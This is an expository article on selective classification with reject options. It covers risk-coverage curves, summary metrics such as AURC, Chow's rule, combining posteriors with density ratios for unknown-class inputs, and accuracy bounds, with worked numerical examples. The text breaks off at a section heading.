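# Selective classification with generative and discriminative classifiers: risk-coverage trade-offs

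## Reject options and the two kinds of classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers do this for every input, even those on which they do little better than guessing. A selective classifier, also called a classifier with a reject option, adds a rule for whether to answer or abstain on each input. The rejected inputs can go to a human expert or to a slower, more accurate model. Because a selective classifier leaves some inputs unanswered, comparing two of them requires measuring both how often each one answers and how often its answers are wrong.

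The underlying classifier may be discriminative or generative. A discriminative classifier models the probability of each class given the input. A generative classifier models the distribution of inputs within each class and picks the class that best accounts for the input. Generative classifiers are appealing for rejection because they also assign a likelihood to the input itself, which one might expect to be low for unusual inputs.

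The reject option originated in work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss or the one with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, credit this paper and its 1970 successor. Chow assumed in both papers that the designer knows the underlying probabilities completely. El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the designer only a finite sample, and called the resulting problem the risk-coverage trade-off. Their theorems cover the noise-free case, where some classifier under consideration labels every input correctly and no input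 is truly ambiguous. Even in this case, they show that for linear classifiers there is a distribution of inputs on which any guarantee of zero errors forces the learner to reject everything.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, carried the definitions over to deep networks. A selective classifier is a pair $(f,g)$, in which $f$ is the classifier and $g(x)$ equals 1 if the pair answers on input $x$ and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

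$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $y$ is the true class, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a test set, coverage is the fraction of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong.

In practice the rule $g$ nearly always compares a confidence score with a threshold and rejects inputs that score below it. Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the score need only rank the inputs. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the curve unchanged, so a score can work well for rejection even if it is useless as a probability.

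A user must choose one point on the curve. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) describe the two usual ways to do this. The user can set a target risk and seek the highest coverage without exceeding that risk, or set a target coverage and seek the lowest risk. For a target coverage of 80 percent, the threshold is the 20th percentile of the scores on held-out data.

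The table lists ten invented predictions, from most to least confident, to show how to build a risk-coverage curve by hand. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the classifier answers that input and all those above it. The last column gives the risk if the same ten answers were reordered so that every correct one ranked above every wrong one.

| Rank | Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk under perfect ordering |
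|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.77 | right | 0.7 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.52 | right | 0.9 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
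| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The bottom row is the ordinary classifier, which answers every input and gets three in ten wrong. Rejecting the input with score 0.41 removes an error and lowers the risk to 0.22. Rejecting the next one removes a correct answer and raises the risk to 0.25. The high-scoring mistake at rank 4 keeps the risk above zero until coverage falls to 0.3. Any threshold that rejects that mistake also rejects the three correct answers at ranks 5 to 7. The gap between the last two columns is ranking error, the loss from scoring some wrong answers above correct ones. The last column depends only on full-coverage accuracy.

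Researchers build real curves in the same way from thousands of predictions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, keeps the most confident share of the test predictions and varies that share from $1/n$ to 1, where $n$ is the number of predictions. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) drew a curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes and has 10,000 test images. Their confidence score was the softmax response, the largest of the network's class probabilities. The risk was about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 when the network answered only the more confident half. The left end of any such curve is less reliable, because few predictions remain there and a single confident error can raise the risk a lot.

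### What one number hides

Geifman and colleagues also proposed a summary, the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It is the average of the selective risks down the table:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the selective risk on the $i$ most confident inputs. Lower is better. The ten predictions give 0.153. Rejection in random order would give, on average, a flat curve at the overall error rate and so an AURC of 0.30.

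Even with perfect ordering, a classifier with three errors in ten would have an AURC of 0.065, so that part of the 0.153 is unavoidable. Excess AURC subtracts it, leaving 0.088. For a large test set with error rate $r$, Geifman and colleagues approximate the unavoidable part by $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. On their CIFAR-100 network the exact value was 0.04802 and the approximation 0.04800. For the ten predictions here, the approximation is much less accurate, giving 0.050 instead of 0.065. A further variant, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies to identifying molecules from mass spectra, divides the excess by the difference between the AURCs of random and perfect ordering, so that 0 means perfect ordering and 1 means ordering no better than random. The ten predictions score 0.38 on this measure.

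The classifier in the table is A. A hypothetical classifier B gets four of ten inputs wrong, at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10 of its own ordering. The generalized area in the last row divides the errors at each threshold by all ten inputs, including the rejected ones.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at coverage 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Selective risk at coverage 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
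| AURC | 0.153 | 0.149 |
| Excess AURC | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| Generalized area (AUGRC) | 0.110 | 0.120 |

The risk-coverage curves cross, so A is the better choice for a user who needs an answer to every input, and B is better for a user who accepts answers to four in ten. Their AURCs are almost equal and don't show that the choice depends on coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that AURC estimates the expected risk for someone who picks the target coverage uniformly at random, which few users do. B has a much better excess AURC than A because that metric discounts B's extra error.

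Researchers disagree about which summary measure to use. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the main measure for every method meant to detect a classifier's mistakes, because it weighs accuracy and ranking together. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including Jaeger, objected that AURC puts too much weight on confident errors. In classifier A, the mistake at rank 4 alone accounts for 72 percent of the total. They also note that excess AURC still varies with accuracy, an influence it was meant to remove. Their replacement, the generalized area, ranks A first on the invented data, reversing the AURC result. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching measures changed the ranking of the scores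 on five of the datasets. A small difference in AURC between two classifiers is therefore weak evidence that either is better, and when the intended use is known, it is better to compare their risk at the relevant coverage.

### Two routes to a class posterior

Both kinds of classifier can produce a class posterior, the probability $p(y\mid x)$ of each class given the input, which sums to one over the classes. A softmax network gets there directly. Its last layer computes one number $v_k$ per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

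$$p(y=i\mid x) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

The softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, up to rounding. It produces positive numbers that sum to one from any logits, so it takes training to make them good estimates. Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that the usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Averaged over the training distribution, this loss equals the divergence between the true posterior and the network's, plus a constant. Minimising it therefore moves the network's posterior towards the true one on inputs like the training data, but does not constrain the outputs on other inputs.

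A generative classifier starts from $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the input under each class, and from $p(y)$, the frequency of the class. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The denominator is $p(x)$, the density of the input, which many papers call its likelihood. Suppose that 4 and 9 are the only classes and equally common, and that an image has $p(x\mid 4)=3\times10^{-50}$ and $p(x\mid 9)=1\times10^{-50}$. The posterior for 4 is 0.75 and the density is $2\times10^{-50}$. A smudge with values of $3\times10^{-70}$ and $1\times10^{-70}$ has the same posterior, but its density is lower by a factor of $10^{20}$. A rule that rejects by density can therefore separate the image from the smudge, which a rule that rejects by posterior cannot do. A softmax network trained only on labels does not estimate $p(x)$, so it provides no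 density for such a rule to use.

Modelling the inputs is the harder task, and in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) quote Vladimir Vapnik's advice against solving a more general problem on the way to a specific one. They tested this advice by comparing naive Bayes, a generative model, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. However, the number of examples naive Bayes needs to approach its own limit may grow only with the logarithm of the number of input features, while for logistic regression it grows linearly. Results on 15 small datasets broadly matched the theory, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression usually overtaking it as the data grew. Xue and Titterington ran further experiments in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative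 Classifiers”* and doubted that the two regimes are so reliable. Ng and Jordan's error rates come from classifiers that answer every input, so they concern only the right-hand end of the risk-coverage curve.

Naive Bayes assumes that the features of an input are independent within each class, which is badly wrong for the pixels of a photograph. Deep generative models drop this assumption and model the features with neural networks. Three families of these models are common in the literature.

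A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over short numerical codes, and a decoder, which maps a code back to a distribution over images. Training raises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, so a VAE gives a bound on the density or an estimate of it.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, against a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator produces samples but not a density, so a classifier that uses a GAN with Bayes' rule needs another way to estimate $p(x\mid y)$.

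A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible transformations $h$ that maps an image $x$ to a point $z=h(x)$, which is modeled with a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of the image, $\log p(x) = \log p_z(h(x)) + \log\lvert\det \partial h/\partial x\rvert$. Because every step must be invertible, $z$ has as many dimensions as the image.

To turn such a model into a classifier, one either trains a separate copy for each class or gives a single model the class label as input, and then applies Bayes' rule.

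### Ambiguous, unknown-class and shifted inputs

A classifier may abstain for quite different reasons, and these affect the risk-coverage curve differently. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) divides rejections into ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Both categories are broad. Ambiguity includes regions where the model is too simple to fit the true relation, and novelty includes anything far from the training data, from broken sensors to gradual drift. A narrower division is more useful for reading a risk-coverage curve.

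An ambiguous input fits two or more known classes. If half of readers take a scrawled digit for a 4 and half take it for a 9, the test set still gives it a single label, so even the best possible classifier gets about half of such digits wrong. More training data will not prevent these errors, and a classifier can avoid them only by abstaining.

An unknown-class input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so any answer counts as an error. Xia and Bouganis give the example of a car shown to a classifier of pets. A shifted input belongs to a known class but looks unlike the training data. For a classifier that tells apes from bears, an example from Jaeger and colleagues, an ape of a breed missing from the training data is a shifted input because "ape" is still the correct answer. A meerkat or a house number is an unknown-class input because neither "ape" nor "bear" is correct.

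Risk-coverage curves and tests of out-of-distribution detection score rejections differently. If the classifier names the unfamiliar ape correctly, accepting the animal counts as a success on the risk-coverage curve, and rejecting it only reduces coverage. A detection test may count the same rejection as a success, because it measures only whether the classifier can tell if an input resembles the training data. If the classifier gets a familiar animal wrong, rejecting it improves the curve but counts as an error in a detection test. Good detection results therefore do not guarantee a good risk-coverage curve.

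Once unknown-class inputs enter the test set, the curve also depends on how many there are. If a classifier gets 72 of 80 known-class inputs right and the test set also contains 20 unknown-class inputs, its in-distribution accuracy is 90 percent, but its risk at full coverage is 0.28, and no ordering can keep the risk at zero beyond a coverage of 0.72. Xia and Bouganis give a weight of $\beta$ to a wrong answer on a known class and $1-\beta$ to any answer on an unknown one. At $\beta=0.5$ the two errors count equally and the risk in the example is 0.14, half the error rate. Jaeger and colleagues drop misclassified known-class inputs when they score a test with new classes, which removes only 8 of the 100 inputs here but changes the risk at full coverage to 20/92, or 0.22. These three risks differ only in how the same classifier's predictions are scored. The user can choose the weight but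 can't control the share of unknown-class inputs in deployment and usually doesn't know it, and a curve drawn at one mixture need not hold at another.

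## Theory: which inputs the best reject rule turns away

The best reject rule depends on the cost of a rejection and the kinds of input the classifier will receive. Chow's 1970 paper gave the best rule for the simplest case, in which a rejection has a fixed cost and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $\varepsilon$. Let $m(x)$ be the largest class posterior at input $x$. The best available answer is the class with that posterior, and it is wrong with probability $r(x)=1-m(x)$, the conditional risk of the input. With $g(x)=1$ for an answer and $g(x)=0$ for a rejection, the expected cost over all inputs is

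$$\int p(x)\,\big[\,r(x)\,g(x)+\varepsilon\,(1-g(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

The designer can choose $g(x)$ separately for each input, so the total is lowest when each input gets the option that adds less to it. The classifier should therefore reject when $r(x)>\varepsilon$, that is, when the largest posterior is below $1-\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=0.1$, it rejects inputs whose largest posterior is below 0.9. With two classes, the largest posterior is always at least 0.5, so the classifier never rejects when $\varepsilon\geq 0.5$.

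The density $p(x)$ multiplies both terms in the bracket, so it determines how much an input adds to the total loss but not which option has the lower loss. Two inputs with the same posterior get the same decision, even if one is a million times rarer than the other. A generative model's density therefore does not improve the reject rule when the posterior is exact and the test data resemble the training data.

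In a one-dimensional example, two equally common classes produce values from the normal distributions $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$. The posterior of the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, and the conditional risk is $1/(1+e^{2|x|})$, which is highest at $x=0$, midway between the two means. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the classifier rejects every input between $-1.10$ and $1.10$. It answers 48 percent of the inputs and gets 3.7 percent of those answers wrong, compared with 15.9 percent at full coverage.

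Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, point out that Chow counted all errors as equally bad. If some errors are worse than others, the conditional risk weights each possible error by its loss, and the largest posterior is no longer the right score. For example, if a patient is healthy with probability 0.95, a missed disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, then the expected loss is 0.5 for answering "healthy" and 0.95 for answering "ill". If referral to a doctor has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should refer the patient despite a posterior of 0.95.

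### Target risk and target coverage

The penalty for rejecting an input is often hard to quantify, so a user may prefer to set a target risk. Franc and Prusa proved that maximizing coverage within that target has the same kind of solution as Chow's problem, a threshold on the conditional risk.

The reason is that the target risk $\lambda$ limits the average risk over the answered inputs. Each answered input with $r(x)<\lambda$ leaves room of $\lambda-r(x)$ for inputs with $r(x)>\lambda$, each of which takes up $r(x)-\lambda$. Coverage is highest when the classifier answers all the inputs below $\lambda$ and then as many of the least risky remaining inputs as the target allows. The threshold is therefore $\gamma=\lambda+b$, where $b\ge 0$ depends on the data distribution, and $\gamma$ plays the role of the rejection cost $\varepsilon$.

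In the two-class example, a target risk of 0.037 corresponds to a threshold of 0.1, so $b$ is 0.063. Someone who mistook the target for the threshold would reject every input with a conditional risk above 0.037. They would answer only 27 percent of the inputs instead of 48, at a selective risk of 0.016, less than half the target.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* extends the proof to a third problem, where the classifier must meet a target coverage, and the solution is again a threshold on the conditional risk. Ranking inputs by conditional risk is therefore optimal at every coverage, and moving the threshold along this ranking traces the lowest possible risk-coverage curve for the distribution. The three problems differ only in how the classifier must handle ties. With a fixed cost, it can either accept or reject inputs exactly at the threshold, but to hit a target exactly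 it may have to accept some of them at random. For continuous inputs, ties usually have probability zero.

### When the posterior is only an estimate

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reached a similar conclusion from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. The best score is then the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_c$ is the density of inputs the classifier gets right and $p_w$ is the density of those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is a constant times the odds of a right answer at $x$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the conditional risk does.

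They also proved that the softmax response is an optimal score if, for every input, it equals the probability that the answer is right. This condition is stronger than calibration in the usual sense, which requires only that, for example, 80 percent of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Some of those answers could be almost certain to be right and others close to guesses.

Real networks don't meet the condition, so density could help even on familiar data. Where density is low, a network has few training examples from which to learn the posterior, so its estimate may be worst there. Low density could then flag errors that the network makes with high confidence. Density would be only a proxy for the true conditional risk, and whether it helps has to be tested empirically. Heng and Soh take a more direct approach and estimate $p_c/p_w$ from an input's distances to training examples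 that the network classified correctly and to those it misclassified.

### Adding unknown-class inputs

The argument for ignoring density fails once some test inputs belong to none of the training classes. Let $\pi$ be the share of such inputs, $p_{in}$ the density of known-class inputs and $p_{out}$ the density of unknown-class inputs. An answer is right only if the input belongs to a known class and the classifier also picks the correct one. The probability of both is

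$$q(x)=\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{in}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{in}(x)+\pi\,p_{out}(x)}\;m(x)$$

If every wrong answer costs 1 and every rejection costs $\varepsilon$, the classifier should reject when $q(x)<1-\varepsilon$. Rearranging this gives the condition

$$r(x)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}>\varepsilon$$

The first term is Chow's conditional risk, computed from the posterior over the known classes. The second is large where unknown-class inputs are common relative to known-class ones. Both terms are necessary because neither determines the other. When $\pi=0$, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

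Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved a general version with separate costs for rejecting a known-class input, answering an unknown-class one and rejecting an unknown-class one. The best score is the conditional risk plus a weighted density ratio, and the costs change only the weight and the threshold. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule of the same form. It reduces to Chow's rule if the user attaches no cost to answering unknown-class inputs, and to the density ratio alone if the user cares only about separating known from unknown inputs.

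Using these costs requires some idea of $\pi$, which users rarely know. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoided the problem by setting a minimum share of known-class inputs that the classifier must answer. They then minimised a weighted sum of the error rate on answered known-class inputs and the share of unknown-class inputs answered. The best score is again a sum of the two terms, but the weight on the ratio depends only on the user's choices. If the two kinds of failure count equally and the classifier must answer at least 80 percent of the known-class inputs, the weight is 0.8.

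On a risk-coverage curve that counts every answer to an unknown-class input as an error, the weight on the ratio in the condition above changes from point to point because it contains $\varepsilon$. A score with a fixed weight can therefore be exactly right at one coverage and slightly wrong at others. The product $q(x)$ does not contain $\varepsilon$ and gives the best ordering at every coverage, but only for the share $\pi$ used to compute it.

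### The two scores on one example

For the two classes $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, the posterior and the density can rank inputs differently. At $x=0$ the posterior of each class is 0.5 and the density is at its maximum, 0.242. At $x=6$ the posterior of the right-hand class is 0.999994, but the density is only about $7\times10^{-7}$. A rule that uses only the posterior rejects $x=0$ and accepts $x=6$, and a rule that uses only the density does the opposite.

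Now suppose that one test input in ten belongs to an unknown class and that these unknown-class inputs are spread evenly between $-10$ and 10, so that $p_{out}=0.05$ over that range. With a rejection cost of 0.1, the weight on the density ratio is also 0.1, and the best rule rejects when the combined score exceeds 0.1. The table compares this rule with a posterior threshold of 0.9 and a density threshold of 0.01.

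| Input | Largest posterior | Density | Posterior only | Density only | Combined score | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 0.5 | 0.242 | reject | accept | 0.52 | reject |
| $x=2$ | 0.982 | 0.123 | accept | accept | 0.059 | accept |
| $x=6$ | 0.999994 | $7\times10^{-7}$ | accept | reject | about 6,700 | reject |

The best rule accepts inputs between 1.25 and 2.63 from zero on either side. It answers 34 percent of all test inputs, with a selective risk of 0.07 and an average cost of 0.091 per input. Rejecting every input gives an average cost of 0.100. The posterior threshold of 0.9 gives 0.153 because it accepts nearly nine in ten of the unknown-class inputs. The density threshold of 0.01 gives 0.184 because it accepts all the ambiguous inputs in the middle. In this example, no threshold on either score alone has a lower average cost than rejecting every input.

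A generative classifier has no advantage here if it uses only its posterior. Even if it has learned both normal distributions perfectly, its posterior at $x=6$ is 0.999994, the same as a perfect discriminative classifier's. The low density cancels in Bayes' rule, as in the smudge example, so modelling the inputs helps only if the reject rule also uses $p(x)$.

### Why the posterior misses unknown classes

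Narasimhan and colleagues traced this failure to the fact that a classifier's posterior probabilities sum to one over the known classes. Suppose a classifier has two known classes and the test set contains a third. One input has true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 for the known classes and 0.10 for the third. Another has probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. Because the classifier divides all its probability between the two known classes, its largest posterior is 0.67 for the first input and 0.90 for the second. A posterior threshold would therefore reject the first input before the second, even though the classifier's answer is right 60 percent of the time for the first and only 9 percent for the second.

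They also showed that if the known classes are equally probable at every input, the posterior is the same everywhere, so no threshold on it can separate the unknown class from the known ones. Other scores computed only from the known classes, including the largest logit, have the same problem.

Unknown-class inputs needn't lie far from the training data for this to happen. The 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues gives an example with three known classes, centred at $-1$, 1 and 3, and unknown-class inputs tightly clustered around 3. Known-class inputs at that point have a posterior of 0.91 for the third class, and the density $p_{in}$ is 0.176, close to its maximum of 0.181, so neither gives much reason to reject. Only the ratio of unknown-class to known-class density does, because it is about five there.

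Franc and colleagues then required a rule to accept at least 70 percent of the known-class inputs and at most 20 percent of the unknown-class ones. The exact conditional risk alone could not meet both targets at any threshold. The exact density ratio met them with an error rate of 0.157 on accepted known-class inputs, and the best combination of the two lowered this to 0.133. The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure in tests of out-of-distribution detection, did not show this difference in errors. It was 0.88 for both the ratio alone and the combination, because they were equally good at telling known from unknown inputs.

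### Where the ratio can come from

A generative classifier estimates $p_{in}$ but not $p_{out}$, the other term in the ratio, which describes inputs that are by definition missing from the labelled training set. Franc and colleagues (2024) proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal rule from known-class data alone. This holds for any method that has at least two different reject rules to choose from, no matter how much known-class data it has. The training sample is compatible with every possible $p_{out}$, so whichever rule the method picks, some unknown-class distributions make a different rule better.

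Under the theorem, a method can still work well on the unknown-class inputs that occur in practice, but only by relying on an assumption about where those inputs lie, whether or not its designers state one.

If a sample of unknown-class inputs is available, an ordinary binary classifier can estimate the ratio without a generative model. Trained on equal numbers of known-class and unknown-class inputs, it learns the probability $p_{in}/(p_{in}+p_{out})$ that an input comes from a known class. An output of 0.8 then implies a ratio $p_{out}/p_{in}$ of 0.25. Both Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues build on this idea, but they start from unlabelled inputs collected in deployment, which include both known and unknown classes, and correct for the mixture. The estimate applies to the unknown classes in the sample used for training and may be poor for others.

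Narasimhan and colleagues also showed that the combined rule's loss exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most a constant times the average error in the posterior plus the average error in the estimated probability that an input is known. The averages weight known-class and unknown-class inputs equally, so they include errors on unfamiliar inputs, where training on labelled examples does not constrain the posterior.

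### High confidence far from the training data

In the two-class example, the posterior tends to 1 as $x$ grows, because the log-odds $2x$ grow without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, behave the same way whatever the data. The units in a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

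In the proof, an input moves away from the origin in a straight line. There are finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit, so that logit's softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if two logits start equal and grow at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of distance, the larger probability is 0.88 after 10 units and 0.99995 after 50.

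The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes' logits have the same slope in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common calibration method, does not prevent the effect. With a constant of 10, the input must be ten times as far away to reach the same confidence. A threshold on the softmax response will therefore accept these remote inputs.

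A posterior can be this confident and still be correct. The exact posterior in the two-class example is just as extreme, and it is correct if the input is known to belong to one of the two classes. The mistake is using it to decide whether to reject inputs that may belong to neither.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to bounded inputs. Images are bounded because pixel values lie in a fixed range, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of low confidence on remote inputs, but it does not establish how confident a given network will be on a photograph of an unknown class.

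Some discriminative classifiers become less confident far from the training data. The same paper considers radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions fade to zero, so the logits become nearly equal and every class gets nearly the same probability. Chow's threshold would then reject these inputs, even though the network has no explicit model of the input density.

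### Why density alone carries no guarantee

Dubuisson and Masson (1993) used the term "distance reject" for rejecting inputs whose overall density under the known classes is too low. They paired it with a rule that uses the posterior to reject ambiguous inputs. The term fits classes shaped like clusters, since in the two-class example the density falls steadily with distance from the centre. The pairing also suggests a simple rule for generative classifiers, which is to reject an input if either its largest posterior or its density is too low.

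The optimal rule, however, uses a density ratio. Ranking inputs by density alone gives the same order only if $p_{out}$ is constant, meaning that unknown-class inputs are equally dense everywhere. $p_{out}$ was constant in the two-class example, but not in the example where unknown-class inputs lay on top of the third class, and the density threshold fails there.

Assuming a constant $p_{out}$ is also less neutral than it sounds, because a density that is constant in one coordinate system may not be constant in another. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the change-of-variables formula, which normalizing flows use to compute exact densities. When an invertible function $f$ turns each input $x$ into $z=f(x)$, the density is divided by $\lvert\det \partial f/\partial x\rvert$, the factor by which $f$ stretches the space around $x$.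 Because this factor can vary with $x$, the order of the densities may change even though no information is lost.

In the two-class example, let $f(x)$ be the share of known-class inputs that fall below $x$. It maps $x=0$ to 0.5 and $x=6$ to 0.99999986. The slope of $f$ at each point equals the original density, so the density of $f(x)$ is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The two inputs' densities originally differed by a factor of more than 300,000 but are now equal, so no density threshold can separate the inputs.

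Le Lan and Dinh show further that a transformation can put the inputs' densities in almost any order, including the reverse of the original. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input without changing the overall distribution. Because these results assume a perfect model of the density, better training cannot remove the problem. The results also apply to typicality tests, which reject inputs with unusually high or unusually low density.

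A change of coordinates does not affect the posterior or the density ratio. It multiplies $p(x\mid y)$ by the same factor for every class, and the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. It also multiplies $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. At $x=0$ in the example, the ratio $p_{out}/p_{in}$ is $0.05/0.242$, or 0.21, in the original coordinates and $0.21/1$ in the new ones. The optimal rule therefore makes the same decisions in any coordinates, since relabelling the inputs does not change which answers are wrong.

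Images are usually represented by pixel values, which depend on the camera and the processing software. Scaling every pixel by the same constant does not change how images rank by density, but a nonlinear brightness adjustment can. In pixel coordinates, a constant $p_{out}$ describes images of independent random pixel noise. In practice, inputs from unknown classes are more likely to be ordinary pictures of other things, so there is little reason to expect a density threshold to find them, and generative models have failed to do so in several tests.

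Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that the density of known-class inputs is above zero everywhere. If unknown-class inputs fell only where that density is exactly zero, the density there would stay zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect them all. Other researchers have assumed that unknown-class inputs do fall only there, and have blamed the observed failures on imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere.

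The other objection is that digital images take discrete values, so they have probabilities instead of densities, and an invertible relabelling does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but note that the probabilities still depend on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide the possible inputs into distinct values.

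## Theory: how accuracy limits the risk-coverage curve

A good reject rule gives the lowest ranks to the inputs the classifier is most likely to get wrong. How much this can lower the risk depends on how many inputs the classifier gets wrong, which the choice of confidence score does not change.

### The perfect-ordering bound

Suppose that a classifier has a full-coverage accuracy of $a$, so that it gets $an$ of $n$ test inputs right. The best possible ordering puts all the correct answers first. Up to a coverage of $a$, the classifier can then answer only inputs that it gets right. Beyond that point it has no correct answers left to add. At coverage $c$ it gives $cn$ answers, of which $an$ are right, so the lowest possible selective risk is

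$$R_{\min}(c)=\begin{cases}0 & c\le a\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{a}{c} & c>a\end{cases}$$

With $a=0.7$, this formula gives the last column of the table of ten predictions. The CIFAR-100 network of Geifman and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.71, so its bound is zero up to a coverage of 0.71. Its risk of about 0.06 at half coverage therefore came entirely from wrong answers ranked above correct ones.

*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) confirms the formula with simulated predictions at several accuracies. The simulation drew the scores of right and wrong answers from two ranges that do not overlap, and the curves matched the bound exactly. Building such a score requires already knowing which answers are wrong. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (2026) proves that, for any bounded loss, no score beats the perfect ordering at any coverage.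 It also proves that a score's excess risk over the perfect ordering is at most the largest possible loss times the share of answered inputs that the perfect ordering would have left out.

Inputs from unknown classes lower the bound's starting point. If they make up a share $u$ of the test set, the classifier can be correct only on the remaining $1-u$, so the formula holds with $a(1-u)$ in place of $a$.

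The bound also shows how much coverage a less accurate classifier must give up to match the risk of a more accurate one. To reach a risk of $r$, a classifier with accuracy $b$ must lower its coverage to $b/(1-r)$ or less. A classifier with 95 percent accuracy has a risk of 0.05 at full coverage. To reach that risk, one with 90 percent accuracy must lower its coverage to at most $0.90/0.95$, or 94.7 percent, even if it ranks its answers perfectly. Unknown-class inputs don't change this figure, because the factor $1-u$ cancels.

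Real classifiers usually have to give up more coverage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) measured this loss for networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect individual training examples and makes the network less accurate. With weak or moderate privacy, giving up 20 to 30 percent of coverage was typically enough to match the accuracy of a network trained without the noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, coverage had to fall below 30 percent at every privacy level.

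### When two curves cross

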